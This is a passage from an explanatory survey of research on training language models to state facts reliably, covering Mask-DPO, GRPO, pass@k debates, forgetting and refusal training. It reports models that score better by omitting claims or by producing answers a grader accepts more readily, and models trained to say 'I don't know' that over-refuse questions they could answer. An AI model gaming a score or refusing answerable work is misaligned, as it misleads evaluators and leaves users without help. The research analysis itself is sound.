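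| Tian and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | ranked by confidence | 12.2 | 11.3 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Lin and colleagues, Llama-2-70B | checked against retrieved text | 21.1 | 19.8 | 26.8 | 23.9 |
| Gu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | labelled by sentence | 16.8 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 15.2 |

Only the first row shows a gain in correct claims. If training had mostly corrected wrong claims, the number of correct claims should have risen in the other rows too. With Mask-DPO, the model made about 21 fewer claims per biography, a net drop of 16.3 wrong claims and 4.7 correct ones. The model evidently had some ability to omit wrong claims selectively. This is useful to readers, but omitting a fact does not make it more reliable.

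Researchers can discourage omission when they build the preference pairs. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* used only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by no more than 10%, and trained Llama-3.1-8B to reason before it answered. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, average accuracy on six sets of long-answer prompts rose from 45.0% to 67.8%, and correct claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 25.7. But a judge model chose the new answers over the original model's only 37.8% of the time. An answer can gain correct claims by including more safe facts that don't help to answer the question.

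A score that combines accuracy and recall can also penalise omission. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses F1@K, their harmonic mean. Recall reaches its maximum once an answer contains K correct claims. If K is 20, an answer with one correct claim and no wrong ones has perfect accuracy but an F1@K of about 0.10.

### Does Mask-DPO widen the potential boundary?

Gu and colleagues also compared the best of N responses to each question before and after training, using ANAH-v2 to pick the response with the highest share of acceptable sentences. The table gives the average score in percent.

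| Responses per question | Before training | After training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8 | 70.7 | 22.9 |
| 16 | 73.4 | 89.8 | 16.4 |
| 64 | 76.9 | 92.8 | 15.9 |
| 256 | 81.0 | 94.1 | 13.1 |

Earlier work on mathematics found that such curves meet as N grows, which suggests that training only makes existing answers more likely. Gu and colleagues argue that training must have changed the model's internal knowledge here, because a gap remains between the curves.

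But the gap shrank by more than 40%, and the untrained model was still improving at 256 responses. A lasting gap also has a simpler explanation, because a perfect long answer needs many correct claims at once. Suppose an answer must state ten independent facts, and the model gets each one right half the time. On average, one response in 1,024 will be perfect, so a set of 256 has about a 22% chance of including one. If training raises the model's accuracy on each fact to 80%, a set of 256 will almost certainly include a perfect response. This gap would appear even though all ten facts were well inside the potential boundary before training.

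Leaving out risky claims could also widen the gap, because an answer with fewer of them more easily scores 100%. The comparison is therefore at least as consistent with the model getting better at ranking answers it could already give as with a wider knowledge boundary. A clearer test would be to ask the model for one fact at a time, before and after training, and check whether any of the 256 answers was right.

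### Preference training for helpfulness

Ordinary preference training uses pairs in which people or a model chose the more helpful response, often without checking the facts. Lin and colleagues trained Llama-2-70B this way, with the model as its own judge. Its biographies became about 22% longer. Correct claims rose from 21.1 to 24.6 and wrong ones from 26.8 to 35.0, so about 30% of the net increase was correct. Adding factual pairs reduced wrong claims to 30.3 and correct ones to 23.7, which kept most of the gain in correct claims.

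In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) point out that raters may prefer a fluent answer naming Sydney as Australia's capital to a plain "Canberra". In their tests, standard DPO raised the share of responses with noticeable factual errors in five of seven models. For Qwen2-7B, it rose from 18.2% to 23.8%.

Their version of DPO swaps the preferred and rejected responses when the preferred one is false and the rejected one is true. It also gives extra weight to pairs with one true and one false response. Its error rate was lower than standard DPO's in all seven models and lower than the original model's in six. For Qwen3-8B, the rate fell from 42.4% to 8.4%. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so some of the improvement may reflect its preferences. The error rate also doesn't measure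 how many correct facts the responses contained.

### Tests on short questions and an independent comparison

Short questions test partly known facts more directly because the model cannot replace a difficult fact with an easier one. In Yang and colleagues' comparison of training methods, DPO raised accuracy by at most about three percentage points on any question set.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rebuilt FLAME and four other methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them all the same way. After FLAME training, the model declined 85.1% of SimpleQA questions, up from 81.2%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 18.1% to 21.5%, but the share of all questions it got right fell from 3.4% to 3.2%. Judged only on attempted questions, the model would have seemed to recall facts better. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions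 that invite common misconceptions, accuracy rose by less than one point, which was not statistically significant.

Its biographies also contained fewer correct claims (10.6 instead of 12.0) and were no more accurate. FactAlign, which labels single responses and sentences as desirable or undesirable instead of comparing pairs, did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the four test sets either.

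These results don't rule out larger gains elsewhere. Amatya and colleagues ran each method once, with smaller budgets than the original papers, and trained small add-on sets of parameters instead of the full model. SimpleQA also contains few facts that a model of this size partly knows. When they repeated FLAME's own experiment with 70-billion-parameter models, they reproduced the gain in biography accuracy, but their results did not support the claim that the method preserved helpfulness. A judge preferred the factual model's responses to those of the ordinary preference-trained model 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the original paper.

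## Does reinforcement learning make partly known facts reliable?

Reinforcement learning (RL) with a right-or-wrong reward makes many partly known facts easier to recall, and in most direct comparisons it does this better than supervised fine-tuning or preference training. In the main experiment on direct answers, RL raised accuracy on facts outside its training data by about ten percentage points in three of four question sets. Before RL, the models could already produce most of the extra correct answers when sampled repeatedly. The true gain may be smaller than measured, because RL also taught the models to answer in a form the grader accepted more readily.

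### How GRPO learns from a factual question

The RL method in most of these experiments is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question. One training step works as follows:

1. The model samples a group of answers to the question.
2. A grader gives each answer a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The software calculates how far each reward is from the group's mean, in units of the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
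4. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage.

The table gives the advantages in a group of eight answers.

| Correct answers | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.33 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
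| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.33 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none in the group |

A correct answer gets a push of 2.65 when it is the only correct answer in the group, and 0.38 when it is one of seven. A single rare success therefore gets the same total push as seven routine ones combined.

For fact B, the footballer's birthplace, about 45% of groups of eight answers contain no correct one. In those groups every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the question. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) lists this dependence on sampling a correct answer as one of two fundamental limits of such training.

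GRPO also draws new answers from the model as it changes, while DPO usually works from a fixed set of pairs. If training lowers the probability of the larger town and a third town takes its place, the model will soon sample the third town, and GRPO will lower that town's probability too.

### RL on direct answers

Yang and colleagues used GRPO to train three models to answer factual questions without reasoning. The prompt asked for a single entity, "as concise as possible". For each question set, they made eight passes over up to 10,000 training questions, sampling five answers per question in each pass. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, graded the answers by meaning instead of exact wording.

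They compared RL with three other kinds of training:

- SFT trained the model on the reference answers.
- Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) sampled five answers to each question, trained the model on one of the correct ones, and repeated this with the updated model for up to 15 rounds.
- DPO paired the reference answer with the most frequent wrong answer among 16 samples.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers with greedy decoding, on test questions about facts that were not in the training data.

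| Model and question set | Before | SFT | RFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 63.54 | 62.35 | 65.21 | 64.40 | 69.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 30.15 | 29.45 | 36.70 | 30.48 | 46.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | 23.52 | 29.52 | 27.75 | 24.49 | 31.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SimpleQA | 5.43 | 5.43 | 5.52 | 5.11 | 4.74 |
| OLMo-2-7B, TriviaQA | 54.86 | 57.67 | 59.63 | 55.62 | 65.85 |
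| OLMo-2-7B, Natural Questions | 22.79 | 25.39 | 25.33 | 23.06 | 36.91 |
| OLMo-2-7B, PopQA | 21.07 | 25.74 | 25.93 | 21.28 | 27.48 |
| OLMo-2-7B, SimpleQA | 3.56 | 3.88 | 3.65 | 3.88 | 4.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 49.39 | 51.79 | 53.65 | 52.43 | 59.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 21.42 | 23.67 | 27.03 | 22.94 | 34.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA | 16.96 | 22.07 | 21.16 | 17.82 | 22.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SimpleQA | 4.15 | 3.97 | 4.01 | 4.15 | 3.88 |

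RL did best with every model on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA. Its advantage was largest on Natural Questions, where it raised Llama's accuracy by 16 points while SFT slightly lowered it. On PopQA, whose questions repeat a few templates, SFT came close to RL with all three models and almost equalled it with Qwen.

No method helped much on SimpleQA, where the models' samples rarely contained a correct answer to reward.

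RL also beat two methods that don't change the model's parameters. Taking the most common of 32 sampled answers improved accuracy only slightly, and the results were about the same with anywhere from 8 to 64 samples. Asking the models to think step by step helped more, but the gain varied and was always much smaller than the gain from RL.

Larger models gained about as much. On Natural Questions, RL raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 34.6% to 49.6%. The 7-billion-parameter version reached 34.1% after RL, almost the same as the 72-billion version without it. Replacing GRPO with an older RL algorithm, PPO, gave similar results.

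### Which facts improve

A partly known fact was more likely to improve if the model already gave the right answer fairly often. Yang and colleagues took the Natural Questions test questions that the models had got wrong under greedy decoding, and compared each fact's accessibility before RL with the greedy answer afterwards:

- After 0 correct answers in 128 samples, RL corrected 6–13% of the greedy answers, depending on the model.
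- After 9–16 correct answers, it corrected about 52%.
- After 65 or more correct answers, it corrected about 84%.

Fact B, with 12 correct answers, would therefore have about an even chance of improving. Greedy decoding got the facts with at least 65 correct answers wrong, although most samples were right. One explanation is that the model splits its probability among several wordings of the right answer, so that a single wrong answer is more probable than any one of them. A small shift in probability would then be enough to correct the greedy answer.

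After RL, the models correctly answered some questions they had missed in all 128 earlier samples. This doesn't show that RL taught them new facts, because the training data didn't include these facts and 128 samples can miss a stored one. Some of the correct answers may also be lucky guesses. Measuring how often the SFT versions also get these questions right would show how many of the corrections come from any further training on similar questions.

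The pass@k results support the same conclusion. With one or two samples per question, the trained models found as many correct answers as the original models did with 16 or 32. The gap between the trained and original models narrowed as the number of samples grew, and it nearly closed at 256. RL had therefore mostly raised the probability of answers that were already inside the potential boundary at 256 samples.

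Lucky guesses make this conclusion less certain, because at 256 samples they narrow the gap between the curves even if RL has also enabled the model to recall some facts it couldn't before.

The improvement at small k matters for the essential boundary because it shows that sampled answers improved too, not just those from greedy decoding. But average pass@1 can rise without every corrected fact being right in most samples, and Yang and colleagues didn't test other wordings of the questions.

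### Training on questions the model always got wrong

Facts like B might be the best ones to train on, because the model answers them correctly often enough to earn rewards but still has room to improve. Yang and colleagues tested this by training on subsets of TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They made the three single subsets the same size and measured how much of the gain from the full training data each one achieved.

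| Training questions | Correct samples before RL | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Never answered correctly | 0 of 128 | 83% |
| Partly accessible | 3–64 of 128 | 70% |
| Highly accessible | 65 or more of 128 | 31% |
| First two subsets together | 0 or 3–64 of 128 | 100% |

Training only on the questions with no correct samples produced 83% of the full gain, more than any other subset, although these questions made up only about 18% of the full training data. Training only on the partly accessible questions produced 70%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so the subsets must have taught the models much of the same thing. That overlap suggests a general improvement in recall, or in some other skill that all the questions exercise.

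The model can learn from these questions during RL because training gives it more chances to answer. With five samples in each of eight passes, it attempts each question 40 times. If the right answer has a 0.5% probability on each attempt, it has about an 18% chance of appearing at least once, and that chance grows if training on other questions makes the answer more likely. When the right answer appears, training strongly reinforces it. The average reward on these questions started near zero and rose steadily.

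Some of that rise must be memorisation, because the model saw the same questions eight times. The gain on test questions is better evidence, because they asked for other facts.

The result also seems to conflict with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that long SFT on Unknown facts lowered accuracy on other facts. The results probably differ because SFT trains the model on an answer even if the model can't produce it, whereas GRPO gets no signal from such a question. RL therefore trains the model on facts that it can sometimes recall, along with some that it guesses.

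### Style, guessing or better recall?

Higher accuracy on unseen facts doesn't prove that the models recalled more. They might have learned to phrase answers better, guess better, or produce answers the grader was more likely to accept, since the same model graded answers in training and testing.

To test how much the grader mattered, Yang and colleagues replaced it with an exact-match rule during training. On Natural Questions, the gains fell from 16.2 to 2.0 points for Llama, from 14.1 to 1.4 for OLMo, and from 12.7 to 3.7 for Qwen. This is evidence against a tidy answer format being the main benefit of RL, since exact match rewards format most strictly. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to a lack of rewards. Exact match gives a correct answer in different wording a reward of 0, and if another answer in the group earns a reward, training makes the correct but differently worded answer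 less likely.

But the same collapse would occur if the original gains had come partly from learning what the grader favored. A human check helps separate these explanations. Annotators judged 100 answers from before RL and 100 from after it, produced by Llama and Qwen on TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct according to people | 56 | 64 |
| Correct according to the grader | 45 | 59 |

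The grader never accepted an answer that the annotators rejected, so the models had not learned to get wrong answers accepted. But it rejected 11 correct answers before RL and only 5 afterwards, so its count of correct answers rose by 14 while the annotators' count rose by only 8. Yang and colleagues suggest that RL made the answers more definite and easier to grade.

This could account for a large part of the measured gain. On the four combinations of model and question set in the sample, average accuracy rose by 11.5 points. If the grader missed correct answers at the same rates across the full tests, the true rise would be about 6 points. The same correction would leave Llama's gain on Natural Questions at about 13 points but erase its gain on TriviaQA. These estimates are rough because the rates probably differ between question sets. With only 100 answers at each stage, the 8-point rise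 could also be due to chance.

Better guessing, such as giving common answers more often, is harder to rule out as an explanation. But the SFT models trained on the same questions and saw every reference answer, and they improved much less on Natural Questions. RL also raised accuracy when models trained on one question set and were tested on another, except when either set was SimpleQA. The question sets differ in subject and style, so this transfer is good evidence that the gains don't come from a trick that works on only one set.

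Related facts in the training data could still have helped models on the test, because Yang and colleagues removed test questions about trained facts but kept those that shared an answer with a training question. For example, a model could train on who created Hermione Granger and then be asked in the test who wrote the Harry Potter books.

The reward also encourages guessing. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) points out that a standard binary reward gives 0 both to a wrong answer and to an admission of uncertainty, so guessing never lowers the reward. *KARL* (2026) found that this reward raised accuracy on short questions, including ones unlike the training data, but eliminated "I don't know" answers. If a model declined some questions before training, part of its gain may come from attempting them. Yang and colleagues scored every answer as right or wrong, so their results don't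 separate better recall from fewer refusals. However, their prompt always asked for an entity, which should have kept refusals rare.

### Training and testing on different kinds of fact

In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out help from the training facts more strictly. They sorted PopQA questions by how often the subject and the answer appeared near each other in Dolma, a large public collection of text. They then kept only the questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong in three separate runs.

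The training set had 731 questions about pairs that never appeared together, which the model had probably never learned. The test set had 208 questions about pairs that appeared together more than 100 times. The two sets had no relations in common, so a model trained on directors and authors had to answer questions about composers and capitals.

The model answered 21 of the 208 test questions correctly (10.1%) after RL, compared with two after SFT on the same training questions. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B reached 7.1% with RL and 0.6% with SFT.

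The transfer was somewhat easier than the separation of relations suggests, because almost half of the test questions asked for the composer of a work, which is close to asking for its author or producer. The starting score of zero also reflects how the researchers chose the questions, since a model can easily get a partly known fact wrong three times and right on the next attempt. The reward only checked whether an acceptable answer appeared somewhere in the response, so RL could have taught the model to mention several candidates, while SFT taught it to give one.

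The experiment also compared different versions of RL and RFT, which gives a clue to why RL works.

| Training method | Where the answers come from | Correct out of 208 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | reference answers | 2 |
| RFT, one round | original model | 5 |
| RFT, repeated | current model | 20 |
| GRPO, fixed samples | original model | 7 |
| GRPO, new samples each pass | model at the start of the pass | 16 |
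| GRPO, new samples each step | current model | 21 |

Repeated RFT did practically as well as GRPO, although RFT trains only on correct answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from sampling new answers as the model improves. Yang and colleagues had concluded that the model also needs the negative signal from wrong answers, because RL clearly beat RFT in their tests.

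The results may conflict because Yang and colleagues sampled new answers for RFT only once per round, while Zhang and colleagues did so for every batch. The second experiment also had so few test questions that it could miss a real difference of four points in either direction. It's therefore unclear how much the negative signal matters for facts.

### Training the reasoning before the answer

RL can also train the text a model writes before it answers. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason, on multiple-choice questions about medical codes. R1 led by 23.7 points on direct questions, but by only 7.5 when the prompt told both models to recall the code's general category first. The two models differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that R1 had learned a way to search its knowledge that a prompt can partly supply.

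Ma and Hewitt trained this kind of search directly. They had GPT-OSS-20B reason about TriviaQA questions in groups of eight, and rewarded only the final answer. An exact match with a reference answer earned 1, and an answer that merely contained one earned 0.5. Responses in the wrong format lost 0.1. They subtracted the group's mean reward from each reward but didn't divide by the standard deviation.

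For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned the model on its own earlier reasoning that had led to correct answers. The table gives two scores in percent. "Exact" requires an exact match. For "recalled", another model first picks out the one answer that the response most supports, so listing several guesses doesn't help.

| Question set | Exact, before | Exact, after RL | Recalled, before | Recalled, after fine-tuning | Recalled, after RL |
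|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5 | 63.6 | 60.1 | 63.8 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 6.0 | 18.2 | 30.7 | 31.5 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 7.5 | 17.0 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

On TriviaQA, exact matches rose by 27.1 points but recalled answers rose by only 9.9 points, so most of the increase in exact matches came from a change of format, which the reward explicitly favoured. The model also recalled more answers on the other question sets, but those gains were much smaller, and the one on SimpleQA was not statistically significant.

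Ordinary SFT on bare answers did much worse, scoring at most 26.3% on TriviaQA. The same model had scored 45.2% with its reasoning switched off and no extra training, so this version of SFT evidently damaged the model and is a poor baseline for judging RL.

It is also unclear whether RL improved the reasoning. On TriviaQA, its average length rose only from 94 to 107 tokens, and Ma and Hewitt saw no consistent improvement when they read it. The trained model often named the right answer sooner. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model repeated the name "Abdul Hamid" several times and gave it as the answer, while the trained model immediately named Rudyard Kipling. RL may therefore have improved direct recall, even though the training included reasoning. Testing the trained model with its reasoning switched off would help show whether it did.

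Rewarding only the final answer can also reinforce false statements in the reasoning behind it. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) found that RL on factual questions made models much more likely to repeat false facts they had produced during training. The effect was generally strongest for questions with few correct responses. In mathematics, a rare success may reveal a method that works on other problems, but the paper notes that simple recall offers no such method. Training on the hard questions that produced the largest gains for Yang and colleagues may therefore be riskier when the model reasons before answering.

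### The dispute over pass@k in mathematics

Researchers had already debated whether RL gives models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Most of that work used mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The RL-trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts at each problem solved about 9% more problems without RL than with it. On a set of competition problems, the original model could also solve, with enough attempts, nearly everything that the RL-trained model solved.

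Lucky answers don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it solved on fewer than 5% of attempts, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also found that a model could solve more problems after training on worked solutions from a stronger model, which supplied methods the weaker model lacked.

Later work found a similar pattern. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong under greedy decoding but right after RL. The original model solved each of them within 64 attempts. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that RL can make a model produce some of its existing correct solutions more reliably but lose others. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, the losses are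 mostly on problems whose correct solutions are too rare to appear reliably in the small groups that GRPO samples.

*ProRL* (2025) took the opposite view, that RL can expand what a model is able to solve if training continues for long enough. Several other experiments support some expansion:

- *h1* (2025) trained a model on progressively longer chains of simple problems. It beat the original model even at k = 128, while standard RL on the simple problems did not.
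- *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed the training objective. The resulting model solved three competition problems that neither the original model nor a GRPO version solved in 4,096 attempts.
- *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) used artificial problems. After RL, a model could reliably solve hard ones within 16 attempts, although the pretrained model practically never solved them in 1,024.

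*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the results. Once a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256. More training on that problem cannot improve pass@256, but it can still narrow the model's range of answers and make it unable to solve other problems. In the paper's experiment, RL enabled the model to solve some previously unsolved problems, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number.

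Most of the drop in pass@256 came late in training. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@256 on two benchmarks fell from 75.2% to 70.6%, while pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems the model got wrong in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's level on difficult benchmarks.

The result from Chen and colleagues looks similar to the factual result from Yang and colleagues, but the training signal was different. Chen and colleagues gave wrong answers a reward of −1 and didn't subtract a group mean, so when all eight answers in a group were wrong, training still made all eight less likely. In the GRPO experiments on facts, a group with no correct answers had no effect, so learning could start only after the model produced a correct answer. Eight failed attempts are also much weaker evidence that a question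 is difficult than 128 failed attempts.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) concludes that RL mainly helps models finish their answers and answer more reliably, and only rarely lets them solve problems they couldn't solve before. Such gains are possible, but the results that show them mostly depend on a special sequence of problems, a changed objective or an artificial task. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that standard RL struggles to produce them because a model has no successful attempts to learn from on problems beyond its reach.

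In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the trained models' advantage over the original models shrank as k grew, but the original models did not clearly overtake them by k = 256. The potential boundary for facts therefore stayed roughly where it was, whereas Yue and colleagues saw it narrow markedly in mathematics.

The other difference is that a model can build a new solution from steps it already knows. Easier problems can teach those steps, which is how the training in *h1* enabled the model to solve harder problems. But answering easier questions can't give a model the name of a village's first postmaster if its parameters don't contain it. If RL happened to reward a correct guess about fact D, the model could memorise that name, but this wouldn't help it name the postmaster of the next village.

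## Can training make known facts less reliable?

Training can make a model worse at stating facts it used to get right. New facts can interfere with old ones, and practice on short factual answers can change how the model responds to every kind of request. A model can also learn to say "I don't know" to questions it could have answered. In each case, the parameters may still hold the fact.

### Interference from unfamiliar facts

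Gekhman and colleagues found that a model became less accurate on other facts as it learned Unknown ones. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2026) investigated why, using 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They taught a small Qwen model the facts about 2,000 of these people, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of those people and tested it on the other half. In four variants of the fine-tuning set, they replaced every question of one type, such as birth years, with questions about the 1,000 people the model had never seen.

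The model answered 54.9% of the test birth-year questions correctly after training on familiar birth years, but only 25.2% after training on unfamiliar ones. Accuracy on the other three types fell by 26 to 33 points when unfamiliar questions replaced their familiar ones, while types that kept their familiar questions lost at most about three points. With real facts from EntityQuestions, accuracy on the replaced type fell by about 37 points on average.

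These figures compare two fine-tuned models, so they don't measure forgetting alone. Some of the gap may come from practice that only the first model received. Keeping some familiar facts of the same type in the training set greatly reduced the harm. When they were removed, even a small number of unfamiliar facts was harmful.

Dang and colleagues traced the losses to attention. After training on unfamiliar facts, the model attended less to the person's name as it began its answer, and larger drops in attention went with larger losses of accuracy. This fits Ghosal and colleagues' theory that training on poorly stored facts leads a model to ignore the subject and rely on the rest of the question. Penalising changes to the attention layers' outputs restored much of the lost accuracy, including on real-world questions. But on those questions, attention to the name fell even further under the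 penalty, so weaker attention to the name can't be the whole explanation.

Ending training with a small amount of familiar material repaired most of the damage. In this test, called KnownPatch, the model trained first on unfamiliar facts of all four types and then on familiar ones, which made up 5–20% of the data. At 20%, it was nearly as accurate as a model trained only on familiar facts. The same data in shuffled order worked much less well. The patch also helped with types of fact it didn't include, so it did more than refresh particular answers.

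The training did more harm to questions that shared the training task's wording than to questions that shared its meaning. The researchers trained the model on a task that required a short chain of reasoning about unfamiliar facts, then tested it on variants of that task. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on questions with similar words but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on paraphrases in different words. A model's recall of a fact can therefore become unreliable under one phrasing while remaining reliable under another.

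### Which old facts suffer most

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* measured how learning new facts affects a model's recall of facts it already knew. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and tracked the model's accuracy on other HighlyKnown facts. That accuracy peaked at 93% within the first two passes through the training data, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts. When the training set had no Unknown facts, accuracy stayed near 95%.

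After fine-tuning, accuracy was about 21 points lower than before on partly known (MaybeKnown) facts and 13 points lower on HighlyKnown ones. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, showed the same difference.

To find the cause, the researchers taught the model invented places and their countries. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random codes. The model learned all of them, but learning a million name-like places lowered its score on real places by 39 points, while learning a million codes lowered it by at most four. If the cause were a lack of storage, the codes should have done similar damage.

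The paper explains this by treating the model as a memory that looks up each answer from an internal representation of the subject. Learning a new fact also changes the scores of answers for similar subjects, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes Milan slightly towards Greece. The chance of forgetting an old fact is roughly:

Pr(forget) ≈ g(m / (η√(S / d))), with S = Σ ρⱼ²

- m is the margin by which the right answer's score leads the runner-up's.
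- ρⱼ is the overlap between the old subject's representation and that of new subject j, and S adds up the squares of these overlaps.
- η is the learning rate, and d is the number of dimensions in the representation.
- g is a decreasing function, so forgetting becomes more likely as the margin shrinks or the overlaps add up.

The correct answer for a partly known fact has at best a small margin over wrong answers, so a little interference can put a wrong answer ahead. The formula relies on strong simplifications, and the paper uses it to predict which facts interference will affect more, not how many the model will forget.

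The paper's remedy is self-distillation. The researchers trained the model on familiar facts for one pass, froze a copy, then penalised the model for drifting from the copy's output probabilities while it learned the new facts. Performance on HighlyKnown facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. Training only the attention layers also protected the old facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones.

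The losses may be smaller in ordinary instruction training. After standard fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public instruction set, factual accuracy was 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points lower than before fine-tuning. With self-distillation, accuracy ended 3.1 points higher than before fine-tuning.

### Changes in general behaviour

Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, found another kind of damage. They fine-tuned three instruction-following models of about 4 billion parameters on 9,600 short questions and answers about either engineering or recent biomedical research. Scores on five general benchmarks fell by an average of 28.1 points.

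Much of the loss came from a change in how the models answered. On a test of following instructions, the typical response shrank from 190 words to 20. When asked to write a letter in lowercase urging a friend to vote, one fine-tuned model wrote a single sentence that began with a capital letter. Scores fell sharply on every benchmark that required a written answer, but fell by 0.4 points on MMLU, where the researchers only compared the probabilities of the listed options.

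InstructReplay has the original model answer 9,600 general instructions before fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, a penalty keeps the model's probabilities on those saved answers close to the original ones. This cut the average loss from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models learned as many new facts as with standard fine-tuning. In a simpler version that trained directly on saved text, the loss was 3.1 points with the models' own answers and 7.5 with the answers that came with the instruction set.

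None of the five benchmarks directly measures recall of old facts. Four test instruction following, mathematics, reasoning and code, and a model that answers every request in one sentence might still name a capital correctly. MMLU comes closest, but its questions are multiple choice. InstructReplay did slightly worse on MMLU than standard fine-tuning, with a loss of 1.3 points.

What a penalty protects seems to depend on where the developer applies it. Self-distillation on factual questions preserved other facts, but scores on general benchmarks still fell by 20.6 points when Shi and colleagues applied a similar penalty to the new domain answers.

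### Learning to say "I don't know"

Developers often want a model to decline questions it can't answer. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to do this. They sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and labelled the question as known only if all ten were right. The training data paired each known question with one of the model's own correct answers and every other question with a refusal.

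On Natural Questions, 24.65% of the questions met the ten-out-of-ten standard, but the fine-tuned model answered only 15.93% correctly. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a fall in accuracy. The real drop was probably larger, because the 24.65% leaves out questions the model got right only some of the time, which would count toward its ordinary accuracy before training.

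Before training, the model knew the answers to 45.05% of the TriviaQA questions by the same standard. After training, it refused to answer more than two-fifths of those, or 19.24% of all the questions. Preference training with DPO reduced the problem, and the model answered 39.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 28.6% after supervised fine-tuning. However, it also declined fewer of the questions it didn't know.

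Zhu and colleagues give two reasons for this over-refusal. First, similar questions can have opposite labels, one to answer and the other to refuse. A model may be able to name the city that O'Hare airport serves but not the one that Chicago Rockford airport serves, and training it to refuse the Rockford question can make it refuse the O'Hare question too. Second, the labels stay fixed while the model changes during training. In one test, brief training on well-known questions improved the model's results on 69% of the questions it had mostly got wrong, but the usual method would still have taught it to refuse them.

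Their own method leaves out such questions and assigns refusal labels only to those on which the model is least certain. It helped only a little on Natural Questions, where Llama-3-8B answered 19.0% of questions correctly, compared with 17.2% with the usual method and 40.3% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on similar data without refusal labels also lowered the score, to 21.0%, so the labels don't explain all of the loss.

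### Should the model answer fact B?

For fact A, the famous author, the model should answer, and for fact D, the village postmaster, it should decline. Fact B, the footballer's birthplace, is harder because the model gives the right town in 12 of 128 samples. Suppose a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c. If p is the chance of being right, the expected reward for answering is:

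p − c(1 − p)

Answering beats declining only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). With a penalty of c = 1, the model must be right more than half the time. For fact B, p is about 0.094, so answering scores −0.81 on average and declining is better. Answering would be better only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about 0.10. With greedy decoding, the model always gives the wrong town, so any penalty favours declining.

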